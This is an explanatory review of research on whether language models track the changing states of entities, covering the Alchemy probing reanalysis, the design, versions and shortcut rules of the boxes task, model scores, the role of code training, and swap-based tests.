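The wording of the instructions probably matters too. When Li and colleagues used templated instructions instead of human-written ones, the accuracy of the probe on BART rose from 75.0% to 88.2% for individual beakers and from 7.6% to 35.9% for whole states. Some of its failures on the original data may therefore come from instructions that are hard to interpret. But the templated results are not split into trivial and non-trivial cases, and the templated data may contain more easy cases.

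Li and colleagues could also point to the whole-state scores, which they had emphasised from the start. T5 got 14.3% of whole states right and BART 7.6%, while both simple rules scored zero. The reanalysis doesn't change these figures, but the combined rule would be a stronger baseline. Each text has seven beakers, so it contains 7 × 0.124 = 0.87 non-trivial cases on average. Even if no text had more than one, 13% of the texts would have none. A perfect version of the combined rule would get all of these right, so it would score at least 13%, close to T5 and above BART. It would score higher if non-trivial cases tended to occur together in the same text.

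A full BART decoder, trained to write out the state from the same activations, got 53.5% of whole states right, which is the hardest result for the critics to explain. The combined rule could match this only if at least 53.5% of the texts contained just trivial cases. The remaining texts would then have to average about 1.9 non-trivial cases each, which is possible in texts with up to four instructions. Neither paper scores the decoder separately on non-trivial cases, although doing so would help show whether the activations contain the new amounts.

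The reanalysis also doesn't explain why BART did no better than chance when Toshniwal and colleagues asked it to choose a possible next instruction. Even a crude record of which beakers are empty should help with that task, because an empty beaker can't be drained or poured from.

Kim and Schuster conclude that the 2021 results "do not provide conclusive evidence for non-trivial state tracking abilities", and say it is unclear whether this is due to the set-up or the models. Their conclusion seems right. There is good evidence that the probe found more than the opening description, but very little that it found amounts or colours a reader would have to work out.

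### How later work treats the 2021 result

The original authors don't seem to have published a direct reply, but they helped with the reanalysis. Kim and Schuster used model outputs from Li and acknowledge discussions with Jacob Andreas.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, still cite the 2021 study as evidence that large language models encode state information in their representations. In the same sentence, they cite Kim and Schuster's paper for its finding that large models can learn to solve state tracking problems, but they don't mention the reanalysis. Their claim about the 2021 study is defensible if "state information" includes knowing that a beaker is empty. If it means that the models kept track of the contents of each beaker, theSUPPORTING score came almost entirely from trivial cases. Tang and colleagues, whose co-authors include Kim and Schuster,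 describe the 2021 study more modestly, as one of several "preliminary investigations" that motivated the boxes task.

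## The boxes task of 2023: four design rules and the shortcuts each one blocks

The reanalysis left open whether language models can't track entities or whether Alchemy and TextWorld were poor tests of it. Kim and Schuster therefore built a new test, the boxes task, in which a program writes every item. They also dropped the probe. The model gets a text about seven boxes and has to complete a sentence about one of them, so no separate classifier can work out the answer on the model's behalf. An item looks like this:

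> Box 0 contains the hat, Box 1 contains the rope and the stamp, Box 2 is empty, Box 3 contains the drum, Box 4 contains the fork and the leaf and the ring, Box 5 contains the brick, Box 6 contains the candle and the spoon. Move the candle from Box 6 to Box 2. Put the whistle into Box 0. Move the drum from Box 3 to Box 6. Remove the leaf from Box 4. Box 6 contains

The right answer is the spoon and the drum. Copying the opening description gives the candle and the spoon, and listing every object that shares a clause with Box 6 gives the candle, the spoon and the drum.

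### The four rules

Kim and Schuster set four conditions that a test of entity tracking should meet. Each condition blocks a different way of getting the answer without tracking the entities.

1. **The states should be unlike those in ordinary text.** This blocks guesses based on what usually happens, such as eggs ending up in a bowl. No such expectation helps with a drum in Box 6.
2. **No single word or phrase should predict the state.** This blocks telling words such as "drain", which gave away so many answers in Alchemy.
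3. **Training and test examples should share few words.** Otherwise a model might learn what to answer after particular words, and fail as soon as someone describes the same event differently.
4. **Filling slots should not solve the task.** Otherwise a model could reuse the answer to a training story with the same layout.

The last two conditions matter only if the model is given examples, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. Models are nearly always given examples, because they are a convenient way to get answers in a consistent format.

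According to Kim and Schuster, no one can guarantee these conditions with recipes, science texts or the data sets from the 2021 study. A program that generates artificial stories can guarantee them, but nobody would write such stories for any other purpose. The boxes task also doesn't require the arithmetic or colour mixing that Alchemy does, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from a failure to track states.

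### How the program makes a scenario

Kim and Schuster define a world as W = (O, n, m, e), where

- O is the set of objects, 100 common nouns for things that could plausibly fit in a box, such as a book, a rock or a brain;
- n is the number of boxes, which is 7;
- m is the most objects a box can hold, which is 3;
- e is the expected number of objects per box at the start, which is 2.

From this the program makes a scenario, which consists of an opening state and 12 operations:

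1. It places objects in the boxes at random to create the opening state.
2. It picks a random operation from those that are possible in the current state. It can't remove a drum from a box that has no drum in it, for example.
3. It updates the state and picks the next operation, until there are 12.
4. It turns the opening state and the operations into English with fixed templates.

The program tracks the state after every step, so it can generate a question about every box before the first operation and after each one. Each scenario therefore gives 7 × (12 + 1) = 91 questions, and the 2,200 scenarios give 200,200. For fine-tuning, Kim and Schuster used 990 scenarios for training, 220 for development and 990 for testing, so the training and test sets have 90,090 questions each.

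The 2023 paper doesn't specify how often the program picks each kind of operation. In a later version of the generator, Tang and colleagues made Put, Remove and Move equally likely. Put and Remove each change one box and Move changes two, so if the original did the same, twelve operations make about 16 changes, or 2.3 for each of the seven boxes. Questions about boxes that have changed six or seven times are therefore rare.

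The program also checks the layouts of the opening states to prevent slot-filling. It gives each opening state a signature that lists the number of objects in each box, in order. The item above has the signature 1201312. The opening sentence comes from a fixed template, so two scenarios with the same signature have opening sentences that differ only in the names of the objects. Kim and Schuster made sure that no signature appeared in both the training and the test data.

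This prevents a model from reusing a whole memorised layout, but near matches are possible. The signatures 2111111 and 1211111 count as different, although they differ only in which box holds the extra object. With four possible counts for each of seven boxes, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 signatures, so many test layouts probably have a near match in the training data. Using near matches is a fairly weak shortcut, because a model would still need to adapt the old answer to a new sequence of operations.

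Most people couldn't remember twelve operations on seven boxes, but Kim and Schuster argue that the task doesn't demand superhuman tracking, because a language model can look back at any part of the text within its input limit. They say the fair comparison is with a person who can reread the text. They didn't formally test people this way, but had no trouble themselves with the text in front of them.

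### Why no operation empties a box

Kim and Schuster left out the operation "Empty Box 4" because, like "Drain the fourth beaker", it would let a reader ignore everything that came before it.

Boxes can still become empty in the boxes task, but only when the named objects are all they hold. "Remove the leaf from Box 4" empties the box if it held only the leaf. In the item above, the box also held a fork and a ring, so the answer is those two objects. Because the sentence is the same in both cases, the reader has to know what else was in the box.

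However, because the generator produces only valid operations, an operation can reveal part of the current state. "Move the candle from Box 6 to Box 2" is possible only if the candle is in Box 6, so a reader who had lost track of the candle could resume tracking it from this sentence.

### Scoring and the baseline

An answer is correct only if it lists every object in the box and no others. The objects can be in any order, with commas or "and" between them and with or without "the". If Box 6 holds the spoon and the drum, "drum, spoon" is correct, but "the drum" alone is wrong. This rule blocks partial shortcuts, such as naming only the object that arrived last.

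As in Alchemy, many questions are about containers that no operation has affected. A model can answer these correctly by copying the opening description. Kim and Schuster kept these questions but reported accuracy separately for each number of operations affecting the box in question. The item above has four operations, but only two affect Box 6, so it counts as a two-operation case.

A box can also change and then return to its opening state, for example if the candle leaves Box 6 and later comes back. A model can then still answer correctly by copying the opening description, even though operations have affected the box. In their main experiment, Kim and Schuster therefore also divided the boxes by whether their final contents differed from their opening contents.

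An overall average would hide these differences. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports that the small model Llama 7B scored 97.9% on untouched boxes and 4.3% on the others, for an overall score of 28.7%. These figures imply that about 26% of the questions concerned untouched boxes, whereas 62.7% of the beakers in Alchemy ended as they began.

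The random baseline picks between zero and three objects from the same clauses as the box. For Box 6 above, the candidates are the candle, the spoon and the drum. If each number of objects is equally likely, the baseline picks two objects a quarter of the time. One of the three possible pairs is right, so its chance of success is 1/12, or about 8%. If it chose from all eleven objects in the story, there would be 55 possible pairs, and its chance would be 1/220.

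The baseline is therefore a reasonable check on whether a model does more than connect objects with boxes. But the baseline ignores the order of the sentences and doesn't distinguish arrivals from departures. A model can beat it by using some of this information without fully tracking the state.

The form of the answer also matters, as a later adaptation of the task showed. BabyLM, a competition for models trained on at most 100 million words, adopted the boxes task in 2025 as a multiple-choice test. Each item has five possible continuations, and the model should give the correct one the highest probability (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Some wrong answers are earlier contents of the same box, the contents of a neighbouring box or the result of the latest operation. Others come from randomly adding, removing or swapping objects.

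These are sensible wrong answers, and several target known shortcuts, but the new format introduced a different problem. Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, found that untrained models scored about 42%, although guessing among five options would give 20%. These were masked language models, which predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Their score for an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and this sum depends on the answer's length and on how common its words are.

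At every stage of training, the models also did worst on items with no operations, which should have been the easiest, and best on items with five. Bylinina concludes that such models' scores on this task are an artefact and recommends testing an untrained model first. The original scoring doesn't have this flaw, because the model has to write the answer itself. Entity tracking was still part of BabyLM's official evaluation in 2026 (*Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, 2026).

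### Five harder versions

The basic version of the task uses the same 100 objects and sentence templates throughout, so it doesn't meet the third condition, that training and test examples share few words. Kim and Schuster made three versions that increase the difference between training and test, and two that make the operations harder to interpret.

**AltForms** changes the wording and most of the objects between the model's examples and the test. The examples use sentences such as "Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C", but the test uses "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3". These examples don't help a model that has only linked the word "Move" to a certain kind of answer. Kim and Schuster intended the two sets to share no words except "the" and "into". In their published prompts, a machine and a bill appear in both the standard and the reworded examples, but two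 shared nouns are unlikely to make much difference.

**Vocab** changes only the objects. The model trains on rare names such as "pomelo", "furby" and "Flav-R-Straw" and is tested on the usual ones such as "book" and "brain". This tests whether the model has learned about the operations or only about the particular objects in its training data.

**NumOps** limits training stories to at most two operations, while test stories have up to twelve. A model might train on a story in which a ring moves once and a leaf then leaves its box, and be tested on one in which the ring moves three times and nine other operations affect other objects. The shorter stories give only 7 × 3 = 21 questions per scenario, so the training set shrinks from 90,090 questions to 20,790. A lower score could be partly due to this smaller training set. Kim and Schuster also combined this version with AltForms.

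**MoveContents** adds an operation that doesn't name the objects it moves. Suppose Box 2 contains the tea and Box 6 is empty. After "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", Box 6 contains the tea, but to work that out, the reader has to know what was in Box 2 just before the move.

**AmbiRef** gives the objects adjectives and leaves them out where the context makes them unnecessary. If Box 1 contains a red lamp and no other lamp, an operation can simply refer to "the lamp" in Box 1. The answer must still include the right adjective. Consider this story:

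> Box 1 contains the red lamp. Box 2 contains the blue lamp. Move the lamp from Box 1 to Box 3. Move the lamp from Box 2 to Box 1. Move the lamp from Box 1 to Box 4.

Box 4 now contains the blue lamp. A model that looked up the lamp in the opening description of Box 1 would find the red one, which has since moved to Box 3. But the adjective is sometimes easy to recover. If the story has only one flower and the opening description calls it "the green flower", every later mention of the flower must refer to that one.

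Kim and Schuster used Vocab and NumOps only with fine-tuned models. They used the other three versions with fine-tuning and with examples in the prompt. MoveContents and AmbiRef use the same format for training and test examples, so they test harder operations but not a change of wording.

### What the basic version leaves open

Kim and Schuster describe MoveContents as "further removing room for heuristics" that avoid combining the description and operations in order. They don't specify which heuristics the basic version allows, but an analysis of its design shows that the last-mention rule, which they don't discuss, solves it perfectly. This simple rule places each object where the last sentence naming it put it.

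The argument takes two steps:

1. The last sentence that names an object states where the object is afterwards. "Box 3 contains the coin" puts the coin in Box 3, and "Put" and "Move" name the destination. "Remove" leaves the object in no box. In each case, the result doesn't depend on where the object was before.
2. Later operations don't name the object, and an operation in the basic version affects only the objects it names. The object therefore stays where it is.

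A reader can find the contents of a box by collecting every object whose last mention puts it there, without working out any of the states in between.

A short story shows how this works:

> Box 1 contains the key. Box 2 contains the cup. Box 3 contains the coin. Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2. Remove the cup from Box 2. Put the lamp into Box 1. Move the key from Box 2 to Box 3.

| Object | Last sentence that names it | Location by the rule | True location |
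|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Move the key from Box 2 to Box 3 | Box 3 | Box 3 |
| Cup | Remove the cup from Box 2 | none | none |
| Coin | Box 3 contains the coin | Box 3 | Box 3 |
| Lamp | Put the lamp into Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 |

The rule gives the right contents for all three boxes: the lamp in Box 1, nothing in Box 2, and the coin and the key in Box 3. It never uses the fact that the key was in Box 2 for a while, so it would give the same answers if the first move were deleted.

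If the next sentence is "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2," the lamp moves to Box 2. That sentence doesn't name the lamp, so the rule leaves it in Box 1 and gives the wrong contents for both boxes.

The basic version meets the second condition, that no phrase should predict the state, for boxes but not for objects. No single sentence gives the full contents of Box 3, because the coin and the key were added in different sentences, but one sentence does give the location of the key. A model can therefore work out what is in a box by looking up the location of each object separately, without tracking the boxes.

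The argument also holds only if each name in the data refers to only one object and every operation is possible. Tang and colleagues confirm that no two boxes in the original data contain objects of the same type. In 2026 they wrote items that break each of these conditions.

The last-mention rule still works on AltForms, Vocab and NumOps. Even with new wording, new names or longer stories, the last sentence that mentions an object gives its location. Good scores on these versions are evidence that a model has learned something general, but it could have learned the last-mention rule. AmbiRef makes the rule less reliable because two objects can share the name "lamp".

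MoveContents blocks the rule only for some questions. If a later sentence names the lamp again, the rule works again, because that sentence states the lamp's new location. The new operation also brings back a phrase that gives away an answer. After "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", Box 1 is empty whatever it held before. Kim and Schuster avoided this problem by leaving out an operation that empties a box. The best questions in MoveContents are therefore about the box that receives the contents, or about boxes that these objects reach later, as long as no sentence has named the objects since the move.

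Several moves in a row are harder still. If the contents of Box 1 go to Box 2, then to Box 5 and then to Box 3, the reader has to follow three steps to find the lamp. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, needs at least log₂(n + 1) layers to follow a chain of n steps if each layer can connect only states that are one step apart. A chain of 31 steps then needs at least five layers. In the basic version of the task, the last-mention rule makes every chain one step long.

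Fagnou and colleagues also suspected that a slightly modified version of the original data was "too easy" because most sentences name the objects. They made a version in which every move has the form "Move the contents of Box H to Box F" and trained small transformers on both. The scores don't clearly confirm their suspicion. A standard five-layer model got the contents of all boxes right in 84.6% of the original-style stories and 97.0% of the stories meant to be harder. However, the two scores aren't directly comparable, because they included many short stories in the harder set to help the models learn.

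The last-mention rule is still much closer to tracking than copying the opening description is. A model that uses it must connect each object with the right box, pick the latest of several mentions and distinguish the box an object leaves from the box it enters. Someone reading the story only to find the key might well do the same. But success on the basic version can't show that a model updates a state one operation at a time. Tang and colleagues suggest that naming the objects in every operation may even make models less likely to do so.

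## What models scored when changed states were counted separately, 2023 to 2024

When Kim and Schuster ran the boxes task on OpenAI's models in January 2023, the original GPT-3 mostly repeated the opening description, regardless of what had happened to the boxes since. A later model, text-davinci-003, did clearly better. The difference led to a debate about what kind of training teaches a model to track entities. All the models in these early studies are now several generations old, so their scores don't describe current models, but they are still useful for understanding the test.

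### The first results

Kim and Schuster compared four models. GPT-3 davinci has 175 billion parameters and was trained mainly on ordinary text. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, part of the GPT-3.5 series, on code as well as text, then trained it further using people's judgements of its answers. The other two were Flan-T5 models with 250 million and 3 billion parameters, which are T5 models further trained on about 1,600 tasks phrased as instructions.

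Each prompt consisted of an instruction, two worked examples and a test story, followed by the start of a sentence such as "Box 0 contains". The GPT models had to list the contents of all seven boxes. Flan-T5 often stopped after the first box, so Kim and Schuster asked it about one box at a time. The GPT models scored lower when asked this way.

Flan-T5 was nearly always right about boxes that ended with the same contents they started with and nearly always wrong about the others, as it would be if it just repeated the initial contents. GPT-3 davinci also mostly repeated the initial contents, but less reliably. It often failed to give them when several operations had affected a box and cancelled each other out.

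Only text-davinci-003 consistently beat the random baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. Its accuracy fell as the number of operations increased, but after seven operations on a box it still gave exactly the right contents in more than 25% of cases, compared with roughly 10% for the baseline.

Kim and Schuster then gave text-davinci-003 three of the harder versions. With AltForms, where the examples use different wording and objects from the test, accuracy dropped only slightly, and only for boxes affected by more than two operations. The model also did only slightly worse with no examples. It therefore can't have learned the task mainly by matching the test stories to the examples.

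The model did worse on MoveContents and AmbiRef, the versions in which some operations don't fully identify the objects they affect. It still showed some ability to track states, but its accuracy quickly approached the baseline as the number of operations grew. Kim and Schuster take the remaining success as further evidence against superficial shortcuts. It is reasonable evidence against copying, but one would also expect the steeper decline if the model relied partly on object names in the standard version, as the last-mention rule does.

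GPT-4, which came out while the study was under way, did considerably better than text-davinci-003 on the standard, MoveContents and AmbiRef versions of the task, though its accuracy also fell as the number of operations increased. OpenAI had published nothing about GPT-4's training data or design, so Kim and Schuster drew no conclusions about why it did better.

### What a wrong answer can mean

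Kim and Schuster's comparison with a person who can reread the text is a good answer to the objection that the test demands more memory than people have. It is less convincing if the aim is to learn whether models follow a story as people do. Drożdż and Heilbron argue that people would need step-by-step reasoning, extra time and probably pen and paper to solve the boxes task, whereas readers normally keep track of events as they read.

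Memory demands can't explain the weakest results, because Flan-T5 was already failing after a single operation on a box, which anyone can follow easily.

More seriously, the scores don't show which ability failed. To answer correctly, a model has to interpret each sentence, find the relevant box, combine the operations and write the answer in the right form. Kim and Schuster accept that an ability other than state tracking, such as working out the meaning of a sentence from its parts, could be the main reason models differ.

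In a 2024 follow-up with Shubham Toshniwal, Kim and colleagues used software that allowed only answers in the right format, because smaller models often broke the format or left out boxes. This raised the overall score of Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, from 55.0% to 62.1%, a gain unrelated to tracking.

### Training T5 on the task

Kim and Schuster also tested whether a much smaller model could learn the task from direct training. They fine-tuned T5-base, the model size used in the 2021 probing study, on stories with the correct answers.

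| Training and test stories | Result |
|---|---|
| Same wording and objects | Near-perfect |
| New objects in the test (Vocab) | Slightly lower |
| At most two operations in training, up to twelve in the test (NumOps) | Above 45% even for longer sequences |
| New wording and objects (AltForms) | Much lower, but above the baseline |
| AltForms and NumOps combined | No better than the baseline |
| Same wording and objects, but random starting weights | Far below the pretrained model |

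The network with random starting weights almost always answered that the box was empty. T5's original training on ordinary text must therefore have helped, even though the similar Flan-T5 models couldn't do the task from two examples.

The near-perfect score and the good results on Vocab and NumOps are harder to interpret, because T5 could have learned the last-mention rule instead of learning to update the contents of each box. The poor result on the combined version suggests that whatever T5 learned depended heavily on the wording and length of the training stories.

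MoveContents and AmbiRef are more informative. When Kim and Schuster trained and tested T5 on these versions, its accuracy fell only slightly, but almost all of its errors involved operations that a reader can't interpret without knowing a box's current contents. A model using the last-mention rule would make errors in the same places, though the small drop in accuracy may mean that T5 got many of these cases right. Kim and Schuster report accuracy by the number of operations, not separately for questions that depend on these operations, so it is unclear how much T5 went beyond the rule.

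### Did training on code make the difference?

Text-davinci-003 differs from GPT-3 davinci in at least two ways, because it was trained on code and on human feedback. To separate the effects of the two, Kim and Schuster tested six models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. All three GPT-3.5 models were trained on code, and they did better than the GPT-3 models. One of them, code-davinci-002, had no training on human feedback. Two of the GPT-3 models had extra training on human demonstrations, which didn't help them much.

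Kim and Schuster concluded that a substantial amount of code in the training data helps models develop the ability to track entities. They suggested that this is because understanding a program requires keeping track of its variables. After "x = 3; y = x; x = 5", for example, y is still 3. Tracking may therefore help a model more in predicting the next line of a program than in predicting ordinary prose.

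This comparison covered a few commercial models whose makers had disclosed little about them. OpenAI, for example, had not published the size of the GPT-3.5 models. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test in 2024 with models that anyone can download. They chose pairs consisting of an existing model and a version that developers had trained further on code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for boxes that no operation had affected ("untouched") and for boxes affected by one or more. The second percentage is an average of the published results for one to seven operations, weighted by the number of questions.

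| Original model → model with more code | Untouched boxes | Affected boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Code Llama 7B | 65.5 → 90.9 | 5.8 → 11.2 |
| Llama 2 13B → Code Llama 13B | 77.1 → 95.7 | 17.9 → 40.4 |
| Llama 2 70B → Code Llama 70B | 99.0 → 99.4 | 49.2 → 59.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B → DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 71.8 → 97.2 | 6.5 → 38.4 |
| Gemma 7B → CodeGemma 7B | 95.8 → 91.3 | 24.0 → 30.2 |
| Random baseline | 41.1 | 14.1 |

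The model trained on more code did better on affected boxes in every pair, but the gains varied widely. DeepSeek-Coder, with 2 trillion tokens of additional training, gained 32 points. Code Llama 7B, with 500 billion, gained only 5 and remained below the random baseline. Kim and colleagues suggest that both model size and the amount of code matter.

Size alone also has a large effect. Llama 2 70B, without the additional code, beat Code Llama 13B by almost nine points on affected boxes. But Kim and colleagues note that including some code in general-purpose models had become common, and that Llama 2 was one such model. Their experiment therefore compares more code with less, and doesn't test whether a model can learn to track entities without any code.

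#### Alignment training and mathematics

Kim and colleagues also examined alignment training, which adapts a model to follow instructions and give answers that people find useful. The best model in the study, Code Llama 70B Instruct, had both alignment training and additional training on code. It got 64.9% of affected boxes right, compared with 59.4% for Code Llama 70B, which had no alignment training.

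The benefit of alignment training was less consistent for other models trained on additional code. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 38.4% to 33.7% on affected boxes. Models without the additional code generally improved, and the smallest ones improved most. Llama 2 7B rose from 5.8% to 24.9%, a much bigger gain than it got from code. Both code and alignment training can therefore raise these scores, even though human feedback didn't explain the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

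Additional training on mathematics helped little. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama 34B trained further on mathematics, got 47.9% of affected boxes right, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama 34B. DeepSeek-Math reached 41.5%, about three points above DeepSeek-Coder. Mistral 7B fell from 28.0% to 19.7% after training on solutions to maths problems.

#### The confounds

Kim and colleagues list several reasons for caution about these comparisons:

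- The data set that made Mistral worse was about 1.5 gigabytes, tiny compared with Code Llama's 500 billion tokens of code. Its failure to help may be a matter of quantity.
- DeepSeek-Math had 120 billion tokens of mathematics, but its developers added them to a model that already had extensive training on code. No model in the study had a comparable amount of mathematics without the code.
- Some of the mathematical data was synthetic and took the form of instructions with answers, while the rest was ordinary mathematical text.
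- Developers used different methods and data for alignment training, which may explain some of the mixed results.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that a model such as Code Llama has been trained on more data in total than Llama 2, as well as on more code. Some of its advantage could therefore come from the amount of training rather than from the code itself.

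To control for this, Petty and colleagues trained models from scratch, each with about 374 million parameters. In one set-up, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from 0% to 90%. In another, they kept the amount of ordinary text fixed while adding code, and trained text-only models on equally large data sets for comparison.

More code made the models better at arithmetic and at translating sentences into logical formulas, but worse at turning active sentences into passive ones and at some tests of general knowledge. Petty and colleagues didn't run the boxes task, so their results don't settle whether code itself improves entity tracking. But they make it plausible that code helps with some kinds of task and not with language in general. The boxes task, with its numbered containers and uniform commands, looks more like a program than most stories do.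 Drożdż and Heilbron later questioned the code hypothesis on similar grounds, after finding that a model with 410 million parameters reached human-level accuracy on short stories.

### How an average hides a failure

The claim that mathematics helps came from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which tested Llama 7B on a version of the boxes task with no operations. The model got 66% of the answers right, and 82% after fine-tuning on arithmetic problems. Guessing among the seven boxes would get 14%.

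Without operations, this task tests binding rather than tracking changes. Prakash and colleagues made it harder by reversing the wording of the descriptions. The text contained "The apple is in Box F" and the question began "Box F contains the", so the model couldn't find the answer by matching a phrase earlier in the text.

Kim and colleagues gave the original Llama 7B and an arithmetic-tuned version, FLoat 7B, the standard task with operations:

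| | All boxes | Untouched boxes | Affected boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 28.7% | 97.9% | 4.3% |
| FLoat 7B | 27.6% | 89.3% | 5.9% |
| Random baseline | 21.1% | 41.1% | 14.1% |

Llama 7B copies the opening description almost perfectly but does far worse than the random baseline when anything has happened to a box. Its average score still beats the baseline, which on its own suggests a modest ability to track entities. The advantage of arithmetic training also nearly disappears when the two cases are counted separately. FLoat 7B, which had that training, is slightly better than Llama 7B on affected boxes and clearly worse on untouched ones.

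The average also depends on the share of untouched boxes in the test. If untouched boxes had been as common as unchanged beakers were in Alchemy, Llama 7B would have averaged about 63% without tracking states any better.

Even the score for affected boxes includes some easy cases, as the results for each number of operations suggest:

| Operations affecting the box | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
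|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,303 | 1,410 | 1,083 | 651 | 288 | 142 | 106 | 29 |
| Llama 7B | 97.9% | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.0% | 71.9% | 43.7% | 31.2% | 21.9% | 25.4% | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Code Llama 70B Instruct | 98.7% | 83.4% | 59.6% | 51.9% | 46.2% | 40.8% | 39.6% | 44.8% |
| Random baseline | 41.1% | 17.9% | 12.7% | 11.9% | 10.6% | 9.2% | 7.5% | 12.6% |

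Llama 7B did much better after two operations than after one, which makes no sense if it was tracking changes. It was probably copying the opening description, which is always wrong after one operation because a single operation always changes a box's contents. Copying can be right after two operations because they can cancel out. About 114 of the model's 161 correct answers on affected boxes came from the two-operation group. Unlike the 2023 results, the 2024 results don't separately list boxes that ended up with their original contents.

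The larger models' accuracy instead falls quickly at first and then levels off after about four operations. Llama 2 70B was right 71.9% of the time after one operation. If it updated the box one operation at a time, with that same independent chance of success at each step, it would be right only about 10% of the time (0.719⁷) after seven. It scored 27.6%. That is only eight correct answers out of 29, but its score after six operations, based on 106 questions, is also well above the 14% this calculation predicts.

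Mistakes may not build up in the standard version, because a model that has lost track of an object can recover its location at the next mention. Some boxes also return to their opening state, which is another possible explanation. Both explanations are consistent with models that do much more than copy but don't work through the operations in order.

### The same division in text adventures

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) applied a similar division to text-adventure games. They tested whether a language model could replace the program that runs a game by giving it the current state and a player's action and asking it to produce the next state.

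Wang and colleagues collected 76,369 steps from 31 games about everyday and scientific situations, such as washing dishes or mixing paint. The main experiment used 2,954 of them. For each kind of action, they selected up to ten "dynamic" steps, in which the action changed something, and up to ten "static" steps, in which it didn't. This selection prevents a model from getting a high score just by predicting that nothing will change.

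In this test, unlike the boxes task, GPT-4 received the complete and correct state before every step, as a structured list of objects and their properties, along with the rules of the game. It never had to combine several operations, so the test measures whether it could carry out a single update.

Wang and colleagues also separated the direct effect of an action from what the world does next. If a player turns on a tap above a cup, the direct effect is that the tap is on. The cup then fills with water, although the command didn't mention it. With rules written by people, and with GPT-4 writing out the whole new state, the results were:

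| What GPT-4 had to predict | Steps with a change | Steps without a change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| What the world does next | 38.6% | 73.8% |
| Both together | 59.9% | 63.5% |

The 59.9% in the bottom row was GPT-4's best score, across all rules and answer formats, for complete steps in which something changed. Most of the difficulty was in predicting the changes that follow an action's direct effect. When GPT-4 had to predict these together with the direct effect, it often got the direct effect right but left other properties unchanged, even some that it could update correctly when asked about them alone.

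The gap between steps with and without a change is small in two of the rows, partly because copying out a long state gives a model many chances to make a mistake. Wang and colleagues also let the models list only what had changed, so the right answer for a static step was an empty list. In this format, GPT-4's accuracy at predicting what the world does next rose to 92.3% on static steps and fell to 22.2% on steps with a change. The older GPT-3.5 scored 74.2% on static steps and 0.4% on steps with a change, so averaging its two scores would hide that it almost never predicted a change correctly.

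As with Alchemy, not every error is a failure to track state. GPT-4 did well on simple properties, such as whether an object is open or closed. Its errors were mostly in properties that require arithmetic or background knowledge, such as temperature or camera settings.

Four of the study's authors also tried steps from the five games where GPT-4 had done worst, using the same written rules. They got 80% right, compared with about 50% for GPT-4. The gap exaggerates GPT-4's general disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues chose its weakest games and then picked steps so that it would be right about half the time. But the 80% score shows that people with the text in front of them can do most of this task, though they still make mistakes.

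Small errors matter more the longer a simulator runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model with 59.9% accuracy per step would have less than a 1% chance of getting ten consecutive steps right. The calculation assumes that every step changes something and that errors are independent, so it is pessimistic for an ordinary game.

Later researchers improved the scores by training models specifically for this task. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same data, first using example answers from a larger model and then using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions. It scored 63.2% overall, close to the 64.8% they list for GPT-4. But it got 33.8% of the changed cases right, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4. On unchanged cases, it scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 73.9%.

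Reinforcement learning raised the small model's overall score by about 30 points. Based on Wu and colleagues' figures, roughly 26 of those points came from cases in which nothing changed.

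## Tests built from swaps, in which every step matters, 2024 to 2026

Unchanged cases matter much less when every operation is a swap, such as "Swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 2", because few boxes still hold their original contents after a long series of swaps. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers used swaps to test language models and to study how a network could track a changing arrangement.

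### Why the shortcuts fail

Here is a story with three swaps:

> Box 1 contains the key. Box 2 contains the cup. Box 3 contains the coin. Box 4 contains the ring. Swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 2. Swap the contents of Box 3 and Box 4. Swap the contents of Box 2 and Box 3.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After swapping 1 and 2 | cup | key | coin | ring |
| After swapping 3 and 4 | cup | key | ring | coin |
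| After swapping 2 and 3 (true answer) | cup | ring | key | coin |
| Copy-the-start rule | key | cup | coin | ring |
| Last-mention rule | key | cup | coin | ring |
| Apply only the last swap naming the box | cup | coin | cup | coin |

The copy-the-start and last-mention rules are both wrong about every box. The last-mention rule solves the basic boxes task perfectly, but it fails here because no swap mentions an object, so the last sentence about the key is still the opening description. Applying only a box's last swap to the opening contents works for Boxes 1 and 4, because the box each was last swapped with still held its opening contents, and fails for the other two.

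Some tests name the objects but not the places, as in "Alice and Bob swap rooms". The last sentence about Alice puts her in the room Bob just left, so the reader has to know where Bob was.

A swap also never resets a box, whereas "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2" leaves Box 1 empty whatever it held. Two arrangements that differ before a swap still differ after it, so deleting any one swap from a story changes the final contents of exactly two boxes. Without the first swap above, Box 1 would end up with the key and Box 3 with the cup, although that swap doesn't mention Box 3.

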